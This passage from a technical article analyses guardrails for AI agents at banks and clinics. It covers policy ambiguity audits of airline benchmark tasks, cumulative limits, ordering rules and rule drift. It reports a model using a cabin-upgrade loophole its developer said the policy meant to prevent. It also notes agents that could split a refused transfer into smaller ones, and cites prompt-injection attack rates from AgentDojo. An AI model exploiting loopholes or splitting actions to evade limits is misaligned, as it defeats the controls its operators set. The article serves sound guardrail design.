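| Policy, section 3 | A clinician signs off every change | R2 | Refuse a change with another order's sign-off; allow one with its own | The clinician may sign without reading |
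| Dose table | No order exceeds the maximum single dose | R3 | Refuse a dose just above the maximum; allow the maximum | Drugs missing from the table |
| Policy, section 4 | Retrieve only what the task needs | None | None | No checkable definition; staff review a sample of sessions |
| Hazard analysis | No dangerous interaction with a current medicine | R4 | Refuse ibuprofen with warfarin; allow it without | Prescriptions from clinics outside the data feed |
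| Hazard analysis | A clinician sees critical results within an hour | None; separate alarm | Alarm sounds for a critical result nobody has opened | The guardrail cannot block an omission |
| Unknown | Every test order must be urgent | R5 | None | Find the source or delete the rule |

The origin labels in the Cedar files of Mondl and colleagues partly provide such a table. Readers can use them to trace rules back to their sources and find the 20 rules with no policy clause behind them, including the one that accepts only urgent orders. R5 represents such rules, which are likely to cause wrongful refusals. Readers can also trace the policy to the rules and find clauses without a rule, each of which may mean a missed case. The files give a specific reason for most of these omissions. But the numbering of the patient identity section jumps from clause 2.2 to 2.4, and the files contain neither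 a rule for clause 2.3 nor a specific reason for leaving it out.

For each rule from R1 to R4, the table lists one request that the rule must refuse and one that it must allow. The first version of R1 correctly refused the receptionist's request, so it would have passed a test suite made up only of forbidden requests. The pharmacist's request reveals the error, because R1 refused it but should have allowed it. The table includes this test only because someone read section 5 before writing the row for section 2.

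## Situations the written policy does not settle

A traceability table works only if each requirement has a single meaning. Choi and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat a written policy as a function that returns permit or deny for every state *s* and action *a*. Prose often falls short of this. Two careful readers of a bank's manual can disagree about whether it allows a particular transfer, and both can defend their answer from the text. The manual then corresponds to several functions, one for each defensible reading, and a pair is unsettled if two of them disagree about it:

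> (*s*, *a*) is unsettled ⇔ there are defensible readings Spec₁ and Spec₂ with Spec₁(*s*, *a*) ≠ Spec₂(*s*, *a*)

The guardrail still has to return an answer. Whoever writes the rule therefore picks a reading, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for situations left unsettled by the policies of two simulated customer-service agents from τ²-Bench, one for an airline and one for a shop. Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed, clause-by-clause audit of a bank's or a hospital's policy, including the banking section of Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026), the benchmark's later version. The airline is a reasonable stand-in because its agent changes records and pays compensation under rules full of exceptions, but it can't show how many gaps a bank's manual has.

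### Four questions for each clause

In the first of the audit's two stages, the auditor reads the policy without looking at any agent's actions and asks four questions about each clause. The questions are easiest to see with the sentence behind rule T1, "A transfer over $10,000 needs human approval." The cases here are hypothetical.

The scope question is whether the clause covers the situation. Raising a standing order from $500 to $12,000 a month, for example, changes an instruction but sends no money yet. The boundary question concerns edge cases, such as a $9,990 transfer with a $25 fee, which takes more than $10,000 out of the account. The composition question is whether the clause combines with the others in only one way. If another clause requires the agent to pay tax bills without delay, a $15,000 tax bill falls under both. The assumption question is what the clause takes for granted.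 "Human approval" presumably means approval by a bank employee, but the wording could also cover approval by the customer who requested the transfer.

Boundary faults also occur in medical requirements. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) examines 64 requirements for haemodialysis. They give one air-detection threshold for flows of 0 to 200 mL a minute and another for 200 to 400, so both apply at exactly 200. The researchers found such faults by having a model translate each requirement into logic five times and using a solver to compare the results. For twelve of the requirements, the translations differed in meaning. After the researchers' software reworded those twelve, all the translations agreed, although translations that agree can still differ from what the engineers meant.

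In the second stage, Cao examined tasks that agents had failed. Cao counted a task as affected by a loophole if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was unclear or silent on the case, and a competent employee could have defended the same decision. Cao excluded tasks whose answer key (the sequence of actions that the benchmark scores as correct) breaks the policy under every reading. Those tasks need a new key and provide no evidence about the policy's wording.

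### Five kinds of loophole

Cao sorts the loopholes into five kinds. PolicyBank uses three classes of gap instead, for the purpose of repair.

| Kind | Example from the audit | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap: the policy does not cover the situation | The policy bars changes to a basic economy flight but doesn't cover cancelling it and booking another | A manual sets rules for transfers but not for replacing the account number of a saved payee |
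| Silent on an edge case: a clause covers the topic but omits a condition | A customer must pay the difference when flights change; does the agent need a payment method if the difference is zero? | A daily limit applies to "each customer"; does a joint account have one limit or two? |
| Conflicting clauses: two clear rules give opposite instructions | Travel insurance appears in one place as a ground for cancelling and in another as a ground for a refund | Every change to a record needs a clinician's sign-off, but staff must record a new allergy at once |
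| Implicit precondition: a rule depends on an undefined concept | The agent must transfer requests it "cannot" handle; does that include requests it could carry out but the policy forbids? | Only the treating team may read a record; does a doctor who covered one night shift belong to the team? |
| Compositional ambiguity: each rule is clear, but not whether they may apply in turn | A customer upgrades a basic economy ticket and then changes the flights | A savings account can't send money abroad, but its owner can move the money to a current account that can |

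A clause can belong to more than one row of the table. The average task in *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built from retail return policies, combines almost three types of ambiguity. The table's categories are more useful as prompts for an auditor than as statistics.

The catalogue has 18 entries, 16 for the airline and 2 for the shop, but Cao counts only 17 loopholes: six edge cases, four scope gaps, four implicit preconditions and three compositional ambiguities. Cao leaves out the insurance clause, the only example of the fifth kind, conflicting clauses, because the one task that depends on it has a wrong answer key. That is a fault in the task, and the clause may still be unclear. In a case study elsewhere in the paper, Cao treats it as open to two readings and quotes GPT-5 output that uses both.

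Five of the 17 loopholes affected the agents' results, across seven airline tasks. One passage compares the airline's 15 loopholes with "only 7" that came into play, but seven is the number of affected tasks. Two of the five loopholes concern the same compensation clause and the same two tasks, so another auditor might have counted them as one, for a total of four.

### The cabin upgrade

In Task 32, a simulated customer has booked three basic economy seats from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. One clause of the airline's policy reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Another reads "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." An agent can combine them in two steps:

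1. Upgrade the reservation to economy and keep the flights, which the second clause allows for any ticket.
2. Switch to the nonstop flight. The ticket is now economy, and an economy ticket can change flights if the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same.

Each step has a permission behind it. Whether the agent may do both depends on whether a ticket sold as basic economy stops being one after an upgrade, and no clause answers that. A programmer who turns the prohibition into a rule has to answer it by choosing which field the rule reads:

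| Forbid a flight change if... | Step 1: upgrade | Step 2: change flights |
|---|---|---|
| the cabin is basic economy *now* | Allowed | Allowed |
| the cabin was basic economy *at booking* | Allowed | Refused |

Both rules are consistent with "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The first treats the customer like anyone else who has paid for economy. The second holds the customer to the original deal, a cheap fare in exchange for giving up the right to change flights. It also blocks a more awkward version of the manoeuvre, in which the agent downgrades the ticket again afterwards.

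Anthropic described that version in the system card (a published report of tests) for its model Claude Opus 4.5. The model had found the upgrade route for itself, and in the card Anthropic calls the result an outcome the policy "was designed to prevent". But the company's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, presents the same route as a "legitimate" solution that the benchmark wrongly scored as a failure. In Cao's runs of Task 32, GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 treated the upgrade as a valid way to make the ticket changeable, while Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the restriction as still applying after the upgrade and declined.

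The benchmark's answer key is also inconsistent. For Task 32, it requires the upgrade followed by the flight change. In Task 45, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change the date because of a family emergency, and the key requires the agent to refuse.

### How much the loopholes changed the results

Cao tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Each model attempted each task four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Loopholes affected seven of the airline tasks and none of the retail tasks. The first two rows of the table show Cao's success rates on the airline tasks. The last two rows show the rates for the same runs with two disputed tasks, numbers 2 and 27, moved out of the affected group.

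| Airline tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 affected | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| 43 others | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |
| 5 affected, without Tasks 2 and 27 | 45.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 45 others, with Tasks 2 and 27 | 61.7% | 46.1% | 39.4% |

All three models do worse on the tasks Cao classes as affected by ambiguity. GPT-5's scores drop the most, although it is the best model on the other tasks. Cao takes this as evidence that the cause is ambiguity rather than difficulty, since a stronger model should cope better with tasks that are merely hard.

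Tasks 2 and 27 both concern compensation for a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent issue a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 interpreted this as requiring the customer to change or cancel something first. In the answer key, the customer receives the certificate without changing anything. In one run of Task 27, GPT-5 changed the flights and then issued a certificate for the expected $150, but scored zero because the flights are unchanged in the answer key.

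There is a good case that the key was wrong, although Cao considers both readings defensible. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned-up set of 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It lists certificates "without required preconditions" among the answer keys that contradict the policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later removed the certificates from both keys. Cao replies that a trained annotator would not have misread a clear clause, but trained annotators do make mistakes. If the key breaks the policy under every reading, Cao's own definition excludes both tasks.

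Without the two tasks whose classification is in doubt, the three models together succeed in 50% of runs on affected tasks and 49% on the others. GPT-5 still does worse on the affected tasks, but Kimi and Mistral do better. The claim that loopholes lower scores in general therefore depends on those two tasks. The second stage of the audit also starts from failures, which makes a low success rate on the affected tasks more likely.

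The evidence that loopholes make agents inconsistent is stronger. Cao measured how much a model's four attempts at the same task differed, on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 0.25 (two successes and two failures). The average was 0.110 on tasks affected by loopholes and 0.068 on the others. Reclassifying the two disputed tasks widens the difference, to about 0.14 against 0.07. But not all of this variation comes from the policy's wording. In its three failed attempts at Task 45, Mistral stated a restriction correctly and then broke it. A guardrail would stop that kind of failure, but in Task 32 it would only make every attempt follow the programmer's choice.

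### When software settles the question

Cao suggests that a loophole matters only where the agent's tools do not enforce the rule. The shop's rules are simple enough to build into its tools. An order is either pending or delivered, and once an order has been changed, the tools reject most further actions. The airline's rules depend on combinations of membership, insurance, cabin and timing, and according to its policy, the software does not check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation.

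| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes in the policy | 15 | 2 |
| Conditional clauses | 24 | 13 |
| Checks built into the tools | 18 | 32 |
| Order or booking statuses that block further action | 1 | 4 |
| Affected tasks | 7 | 0 |

The explanation is plausible, but Cao acknowledges that two domains are not enough to confirm it. The airline has both the more complicated policy and the weaker tools, so the comparison can't separate their effects. An experiment could add checks to the airline's tools without changing its policy, and test whether agents then behaved more similarly in the two domains.

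Some loopholes had no effect simply because no customer in the test raised them. Ten of the airline's 15 loopholes affected no task, and the catalogue lists the reason for nine of them, and for both of the shop's loopholes, as no current task testing the gap. This should give a bank little reassurance, because real customers make a far wider range of requests than 50 scripted tasks can cover.

Even when the tools close a gap, they enforce one reading of the policy, which may be the wrong one. The shop's policy allows the order-modification tool to run "once per order", but it is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. If the tool counts attempts but the shop meant successful changes, a customer whose first request contained a typing error can't correct it. Every agent will treat that customer the same way, so a test for inconsistency won't detect the problem. A guardrail at a bank or hospital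 likewise replaces visible disagreement between runs with a uniform decision, so the organisation needs to choose the reading before someone codes it.

### Why fixing one case at a time fails

Sierra revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks in the later version of its benchmark, including all seven on Cao's list. It changed the customers' instructions or the answer keys and left every word of the airline's policy as it was. For the cabin upgrade, the revisions point in opposite directions:

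| | Task 32 | Task 45 |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction to the simulated customer | Ask for an upgrade first, then a separate flight change | Refuse an upgrade under any circumstances |
| Expected result | The agent changes the flights | The agent refuses the change |
| Policy on changes after an upgrade | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Cao describes these as opposite answers to the same question, but strictly, the revised Task 45 no longer tests that question. A customer who refuses the upgrade can't have the flight change under either reading, so an agent passes with either one. The contradiction was clearer in the earlier version, where the agent could have offered the upgrade but the answer key still required a refusal. The policy still doesn't settle what an agent should do when a customer asks for a flight change and would accept an upgrade.

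Benchmark maintainers can rewrite a simulated customer who causes trouble, which a bank cannot do with its real customers. The equivalent at a bank would be for staff to decide each disputed transfer as it comes up without updating the manual, allowing one and refusing a similar one a month later.

Cao instead proposes adding one sentence to the policy that bars the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for one. This gives the expected result in both revised tasks. But the outcome then depends on whether the customer already knows the workaround, and the rule would be hard to enforce at the tool call because the guardrail would have to identify who raised the idea. Anthropic tried wording that ruled out every path to a modification, including indirect ones, and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 then stopped using the loopholes, but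 it gives no figures for this test. Under Anthropic's wording, the customer in Task 32 would have to keep the stop in Miami. Both wordings remove the ambiguity but give opposite results, so the airline, rather than whoever writes the rule, should choose between them.

### Clauses that need a person's judgement

The nearest medical comparison is hospital reporting law. Minnesota requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of patient-safety event to the state. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) broke down this list and wrote 146 descriptions of situations that the law and its official guidance settle, and 11 of situations they leave open, each from a different clause. The 11 are examples chosen for a test, not a full count of the gaps.

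The team used those 11 descriptions to generate 257 fictional incident reports that contained all the relevant facts. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 of the reports and agreed that the policy did not settle any of them. The models could answer "reportable", "not reportable" or "uncertain". GPT-5.5 chose "uncertain" for 66.5% of the 257 reports, but GPT-5 chose it for only 7.8% and called 72.4% reportable. Both models were right at least 97% of the time on reports that gave all the facts and that the policy did settle. High accuracy on clear cases therefore does not show that a model will notice an unclear one, and a hospital can't rely on its agent to flag gaps that the audit missed.

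*Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a literature review, points out that lawyers may deliberately leave a text open to several interpretations, while formal methods reject such a text as inconsistent. In *A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues report that policy analysts and software engineers differ in how they identify and classify ambiguities in legal texts, which is a reason to include both in an audit.

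Suppose a protocol allows an early repeat of a painkiller "when clinically appropriate". The doctors who wrote it may have wanted a colleague to examine the patient and decide, because no fixed interval suits everyone. If so, the engineer should write a rule that sends every early repeat to a clinician, instead of replacing the phrase with a minimum interval of four hours. The traceability table should record that the protocol leaves the decision to the clinician.

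## Limits that hold for each action but fail over a sequence

A rule with one clear meaning can still fail because the guardrail applies it to one action at a time. Rule T1 requires human approval for a transfer over $10,000. If a customer has the payments agent send $6,000 to a verified payee and another $6,000 forty minutes later, both transfers go through without approval. If the bank wants a person to check before more than $10,000 leaves an account in a day, the second transfer is a missed case. This can happen without the customer planning it, because an agent that is refused a $12,000 transfer may try two transfers of $6,000.

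Doses can add up in the same way. Suppose a patient takes 1 g of paracetamol four times a day. A doctor then has the records agent order a second painkiller, which combines codeine with 1 g of paracetamol per dose, also four times a day. R3 compares each order with the maximum single dose of 1 g, so the new order passes. The patient would then take 8 g of paracetamol a day. The Scottish health board NHS Fife (2025) gives the adult maximum as 4 g a day and warns that taking more is dangerous.

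### Why a more accurate check does not help

A rule that checks one action reads the proposed call and a few current facts, such as the customer's identity and the payee's status. Let *h* be the history, meaning everything that happened before the call, and let *v*(*h*) be the facts that the rule reads. In history *h*₁, the customer has sent nothing today. In *h*₂, the customer sent $6,000 an hour ago. The agent now proposes the same $6,000 transfer, *a*, in both:

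> Req(*h*₁, *a*) = permit, but Req(*h*₂, *a*) = deny
>
> *v*(*h*₁) = *v*(*h*₂), so Rule(*v*(*h*₁), *a*) = Rule(*v*(*h*₂), *a*)

The rule gives the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Rewriting the rule can't change this, and a language model judge has the same problem if it reads only the proposed call. Adding the account balance to the facts would not be enough, because the first transfer lowers the balance by $6,000, but a rent payment last week would have lowered it too.

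Unlike the family practice, which lacked the cardiologist's prescription, the bank already has the fact its rules need, because its own guardrail allowed the first transfer. The bank has to record that decision and make the record available to the rules.

Limits on totals are one kind of requirement that depends on history. Others concern the order of events or a chain of approvals:

| Requirement | Proposed action | History that permits it | History that forbids it |
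|---|---|---|---|
| No more than $10,000 a day without approval | Send $6,000 | No transfers today | $6,000 sent an hour ago |
| Read the list of medicines before changing it | Add a drug to the list | The agent has just read the list | The agent never opened it |
| One employee requests a large payment and another approves it | Send $50,000 | Ana requested it and Ben approved it | Ana requested it and approved it herself |

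*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the earlier steps. The shared record matters when no single agent's history contains the violation. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisory staff's knowledge of pending deals from its traders. If an agent on the advisory side reads about a deal and then hands a task to an agent on the trading side, the handoff can break this rule even if each agent stays within its own permissions. The paper's argument is conceptual, with no experiments. Two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu, whose product the paper describes as an example.

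History-based rules can also have gaps. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies blocks a high-risk agent's external action if no human approval appears earlier in its path. Taken literally, this policy would let a single approval unlock every later external action in the same task. An approval under T1 should therefore name the payee and the amount, and the guardrail should accept it only once. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for $12,000 and send $15,000.

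### Adding up transfers and doses

The repaired transfer rule looks at a total over a time window. Let *x* be the amount of the proposed transfer and *t* the current time:

> T4: require approval if *x* + Σ *x*ᵢ > $10,000

The sum covers every transfer *i* that left the account in the 24 hours before *t* without a person's approval. For the second transfer, the calculation is 6,000 + 6,000 = 12,000, so the guardrail sends it to an employee for approval. If the sum also included approved transfers, a customer who sent an approved $12,000 in the morning would have used up the whole allowance and would need approval again for a $20 payment at lunch.

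The dose rule needs a different sum. An order from last month still supplies paracetamol today, so a window based on when the doctor placed the order would miss it. The sum has to cover the orders that are still active, and it has to count ingredients because the two products have different names:

> R6: forbid the order if its daily amount of an ingredient, plus the daily amount in the patient's other active orders, exceeds the patient's daily limit

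The painkillers add up to 4 g + 4 g = 8 g, against a limit of 4 g. The limit also depends on the patient's weight. NHS Frimley ICB's *Paracetamol… is 1g four times a day suitable for all adults?* (2025) says that dose is unsuitable for an adult who weighs 43 kg, and notes that patients under 50 kg have died on it. For patients of 40 kg or less, it gives a daily maximum of 2 g. A rule with a fixed limit of 4 g would therefore miss a dangerous order for a very light patient even if it added up the doses correctly. The record may also omit some of the paracetamol a patient takes. NHS's *About paracetamol for adults* warns against combining paracetamol with other medicines that contain it, such as cold and flu remedies, which patients can buy without the purchase being recorded.

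The guardrail needs these totals to enforce the limits. In Amazon's product, a rule can't look up a running total, so the agent would have to supply it and could get it wrong. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the guardrail keep a small summary of each task and update it after every step. The summary might include the number of steps so far and whether a person has given approval. For a limit per calendar day, the guardrail can store one number per account. For a rolling 24-hour window, it must store the time and amount of each transfer so that it can subtract the transfer from the total a day later.

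### Reserving the amount before the payment

T4 still fails if two transfers arrive at the same moment. Each check reads the total before the other payment has changed it:

| Step | Check the total, then pay | Reserve the amount, then pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check on transfer A finds a total of $0 and allows $6,000 | The check on A finds $0, allows $6,000 and adds it to the total at once |
| 2 | The check on transfer B also finds $0 and allows $6,000 | The check on B finds $6,000 and asks for approval |
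| 3 | Both payments run, and $12,000 leaves the account | Only A runs, and $6,000 leaves the account |

The guardrail must read the total and add the new amount in one indivisible database operation. If it reads the total and reserves the money a moment later, another transfer can occur in between.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a system that limits how much computing an agent may use, distinguishes a "preflight" check from a reservation. The preflight check rejects an operation that can't fit within the budget but sets nothing aside. A reservation sets aside the most the operation could use before it starts, and the system counts the actual amount afterwards. If the operation definitely never started, the system releases the reservation. If the result is unclear, it counts the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement.

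A bank could treat money the same way. Suppose the connection fails just after the guardrail releases a $6,000 payment, and nobody knows whether the money left. If the guardrail drops the amount from the total and the payment did go through, the customer can exceed the limit. If it keeps the amount and the payment failed, the customer may need approval for a transfer that should have been routine. Keeping the amount is safer, provided someone soon finds out whether the payment went through.

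A shared total also works only if every part of the system reads the same figure. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's shared record is only "eventually consistent", meaning its copies can disagree briefly after a change, and acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. Two simultaneous transfers are enough for it to miss a breach of a spending limit.

The bank could instead divide the allowance among its agents in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), software for coordinating agents, an agent that hands work to another also transfers part of its budget, so the two can't spend the same money twice. The agents then don't need to check a shared total before each payment, but the split can block payments that the overall limit permits. If two agents get $5,000 each, neither can send $6,000, even when the other has spent nothing. The budget code also needs its own tests,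 because an early version of *Concordat* let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount.

### Four ways that correct steps can break a policy

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give a name to cases in which every step satisfies its own policy but the whole sequence breaks the policy for the workflow. They distinguish four types, mostly with examples from commercial insurance:

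| Type | Example | Where the change happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Three or more problems in an application require escalation. Earlier steps reduce four problems to one, so nobody escalates it | Before the check, in the steps that prepare its input | Trace the count back to the original evidence |
| Threshold laundering | Losses above $250K require a manager's review. The check passes at $210K, and then a $75K claim arrives | After the check | Repeat the check on the final total |
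| Cumulative sum violation | Purchases may not exceed $100 each or $250 a day. An agent makes three purchases of $90 | Across separate actions | Add a check on the daily total |
| Context collapse | A reviewer approves an application after reading a summary that omits four of its five important facts | In the evidence that the reviewer reads | Go back to the original application |

They claim that the right repair depends on where the guarded quantity (the number or evidence the policy is about) changes. In the second example, the insurer already has a correct rule for losses but applies it too early. Repeating the check just before the insurer commits to the insurance policy would catch the final total of $285K. The purchases need a new rule, because each costs less than $100 and would pass the existing check every time, and no step compares the day's $270 total with the $250 limit. The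 two $6,000 transfers and the double dose of paracetamol are the same type of case as the purchases.

Kurady and colleagues accept that moving a check to the end of the process works for a single quantity, but argue that no position is late enough when several quantities become final at different steps. That is too strong, since a check just before the insurer commits comes after all of those steps. Their better point is that a late check must have the earlier evidence and the rules that apply to that evidence. In their example of context collapse, a summary keeps a $180K loss but drops the words "under investigation", so the reviewer misjudges the risk even though the figure is right. Moving the check changes nothing if the reviewer still gets the same summary.

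The authority example is less convincing. One step identifies two locations as the same property, another removes a duplicate claim, and a third treats a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Kurady and colleagues count only judgement calls as authority creep, not corrections of plain errors. But the first two steps look like plain corrections. If they are, there were at most two real problems, and the policy never required escalation. A recount from the original evidence therefore requires someone to decide which problems are real. Kurady and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and warn that a language model doing the recount may repeat the judgement of the model it is meant to check.

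The examples are illustrative, and their figures do not come from real cases. Three of the four authors give addresses at runctrl.ai, so they appear to work for a company that sells controls for agents. They describe an architecture that would record every step and recompute the guarded quantities, but they report no test of it and leave validation in regulated work to future research. The match between types and repairs is useful for design, but it follows largely from how they define the types. They offer no evidence on how common each type is or whether there are others.

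### Rules about the order of events

For requirements about order, programmers use past-time operators, which test what happened earlier in a trace. The rule languages of Sankar and colleagues and *VIGIL* (2026) both include such operators. Three are enough for most purposes:

- PREVIOUS *p*: *p* was true at the last relevant event.
- ONCE *p*: *p* was true at some earlier event.
- *q* SINCE *p*: *p* was true at some earlier event, and *q* has been true at every event after it.

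Suppose the practice requires its agent to read a patient's list of medicines before changing it. The rule could use any of the three operators, and they give different results:

| Events before the agent's change | PREVIOUS read | ONCE read | No change SINCE read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the list | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The agent reads the list, then looks up a dose | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
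| The agent reads the list, then a nurse adds a drug | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| The agent never reads the list | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

PREVIOUS is too strict if looking up a dose counts as a relevant event, because the agent's last reading of the list is still current. ONCE is too loose because it accepts a reading from before the nurse's change, so the agent could add a drug that clashes with the new one. SINCE gives the right answer in all four cases, and it also makes the agent read the list again after each of its own changes. But it works only if the guardrail has a record of the nurse's change, which a log of the agent's own actions would not include.

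None of the operators can show that the agent considered what it read. The rule guarantees only that the software returned the current list before the change. Checking whether the new order makes sense alongside that list is left to R4, R6 and the clinician who signs.

### How the law adds up cash transactions

Banks had to define totals of this kind long before AI agents. US law requires them to report any cash transaction over $10,000, which a customer could avoid by making several smaller deposits. The official rule, in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, therefore tells banks when to treat several transactions as one:

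| Question | Answer in the US rule |
|---|---|
| What does the bank add up? | Cash paid in and cash paid out, as separate totals |
| Over what period? | One business day; a deposit at night, at a weekend or on a holiday counts towards the next business day |
| In which places? | All the bank's domestic branches |
| For whom? | Any person who makes the transactions or has others make them, if the bank knows this |

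*Currency Transaction Reporting*, a ruling from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, applies the rule to a case much like the two transfers. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to one human agent of a money-transfer company, then $7,000 to another on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both, so the company must file the report. The law puts the duty on the party that can calculate the total. For AI agents, the guardrail should check the total using its shared record, because each agent may have access only to its own transfers.

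Deciding whose transactions belong together can take judgement. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if one person owns them all. If a bank concludes that they are not independent, for example because they share staff and premises or because one repeatedly pays another's expenses, it should add their transactions together from then on. A program can do the adding once someone has made that decision.

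Customers can also get around any fixed window by spreading transactions across more than one. For example, deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday never form a reportable total. Congress addressed this in 1986 with a separate law, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (govinfo), which makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. FFIEC explains that the law covers any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions. The offence depends on the customer's purpose, so a bank can't establish it by adding up deposits. A bank that suspects structuring must report its suspicion to the authorities.

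The payments agent could divide the work the same way, with T4 checking the total over 24 hours and a person reviewing patterns that stay just below the limit, such as $9,900 every other day. The legal rule is only a model for the design, because it covers cash and requires a report after the event, while T4 covers electronic transfers and can stop one before it happens. The two may also use different time windows. Under a limit per calendar day, a customer could send $6,000 at 11:50 pm and another $6,000 at 12:10 am, which T4's rolling window would catch.

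### What history-based rules cost

The guardrail needs a complete record of relevant events. If it counts only the agent's transfers, the customer can send $6,000 through the agent and another $6,000 through the bank's app, and the guardrail will miss the second transfer. The record must also connect events correctly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a guardrail that is guaranteed to enforce its policy if it intercepts every relevant action and the recorded facts are accurate. FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others, and a rule can require an approval among the events that led to an action. FORGE may block a harmless action if the graph contains a false link, or allow a dangerous one if a link is missing.

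Enforcing a FORGE policy can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. With only a defence that repeats the user's request in the agent's prompt, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, and agents completed 83.7% of tasks when there was no attack. Adding a FORGE policy based on the graph reduced successful attacks to 0.9%, but task completion without an attack fell to 62.5%. The effect on task completion depends on the rules and the work. When FORGE enforced the airline policy from τ²-Bench, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Checking the history took a median of less than one millisecond per decision in the customer-service tests.

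A wider window or scope also produces more wrongful refusals. If T4 covered a week instead of a day, it would catch more split payments, but a customer who paid a $6,000 tuition bill on Monday and a $5,000 builder's bill on Friday would have to wait for approval. Adding together payments from a married couple's two accounts would have a similar effect. The bank has to decide how many routine payments it is willing to delay for each large one it catches. The best limit for a single transfer may also be too low for a weekly total.

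In the records agent, the sequence of two correct actions can cause a refusal. A doctor wants to replace a patient's paracetamol tablets with the combined painkiller. If the agent places the new order before it stops the old one, R6 counts 8 g a day and blocks the new order. If the agent stops the tablets first and the new order then fails for another reason, the patient has no painkiller. The practice can avoid both problems by giving the agent a single "replace" action that stops the old order and starts the new one together. R6 would then check the total after the replacement, which is 4 g.

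## How rules fall behind the business they govern

A correct rule can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose the bank lowers its approval limit from $10,000 to $5,000 after a series of frauds, but nobody updates T1. T1 still allows a $7,000 transfer, which was correct under the old limit but is now a missed case. Drift is this growth of the specification gap over time.

The definition of the gap needs a date to capture it. Let *v*ₜ(*s*) be the facts that the rule reads at time *t*, and let Reqₜ be the requirement at that time:

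> Gap(*t*) = {(*s*, *a*) : Rule(*v*ₜ(*s*), *a*) ≠ Reqₜ(*s*, *a*)}

Rule has no date because its text stays the same. The number of wrong decisions also depends on how often requests fall into the gap. If *n*ₜ(*s*, *a*) is the number of times a month that the agent proposes action *a* in state *s*, then:

> Errors(*t*) = Σ *n*ₜ(*s*, *a*), summed over all pairs in Gap(*t*)

Four things in these two lines can change while the rule stays the same: the requirement, the facts the rule uses, the actions the agent can take with its tools, and the number of requests of each kind.

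### Four causes of drift

| What changes | Payments agent | Records agent |
|---|---|---|
| The law or a business rule | The bank lowers its approval limit to $5,000. T1 still allows a $7,000 transfer | A new law lets a patient's named carer read the record. R1 still refuses the carer |
| A code, list or data feed | The payment system starts sending amounts in dollars instead of cents. T1 compares them with 1,000,000, so it now applies only above $1 million | The pharmacy gives a drug a new code. R3 finds no maximum dose under that code and allows any dose |
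| The agent's tools | The bank adds a tool for scheduled payments. T2 covers only the transfer tool, so the agent can schedule a payment to an unverified payee | The practice adds a tool that renews old prescriptions. R2 and R3 cover only the tool for new orders |
| The activity | The bank starts offering business accounts. T3 refuses a bookkeeper who is entitled to pay the firm's bills | A practice for adults starts treating children. R3 still applies the adult maximum doses |

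A compliance team that rereads the law and the bank's manual every year should find the changes in the top row. It could easily miss the others, because someone can add a new drug code or tool without changing any policy document. The people who maintain payment software or drug lists make these changes, and they may not know that a guardrail depends on their work.

In the example of the children, errors can begin without a change to any document or system. The adult limits were always wrong for a child, but they caused no errors while the practice saw only adults, because *n* was zero for every order for a child.

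Drift can cause missed cases or wrongful refusals, depending partly on how the rule is written. T2 forbids a transfer *unless* the payee's status is "verified". If the bank's database switches to "confirmed", the exception never applies, T2 refuses every transfer, and customers complain within the hour. R3 forbids an order *if* the dose is above the listed maximum. If the drug gets a new code that isn't in the table, R3 allows any dose of it. The practice could rewrite R3 to refuse an order unless it finds a maximum and the dose is within it. A missing entry would then block every order for the drug, which staff would notice, but the block could delay urgent treatment.

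Renaming a tool can have both effects, one after the other. Suppose the bank's developers rename the transfer tool. If the permit for ordinary transfers names the old tool, Cedar refuses every payment. Someone adds a permit for the new name, and payments resume. But T1, T2 and T3 still apply only to the old name, so the agent can now pay unverified payees from other people's accounts, with no visible sign that anything is wrong.

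### TD Bank's monitoring rules

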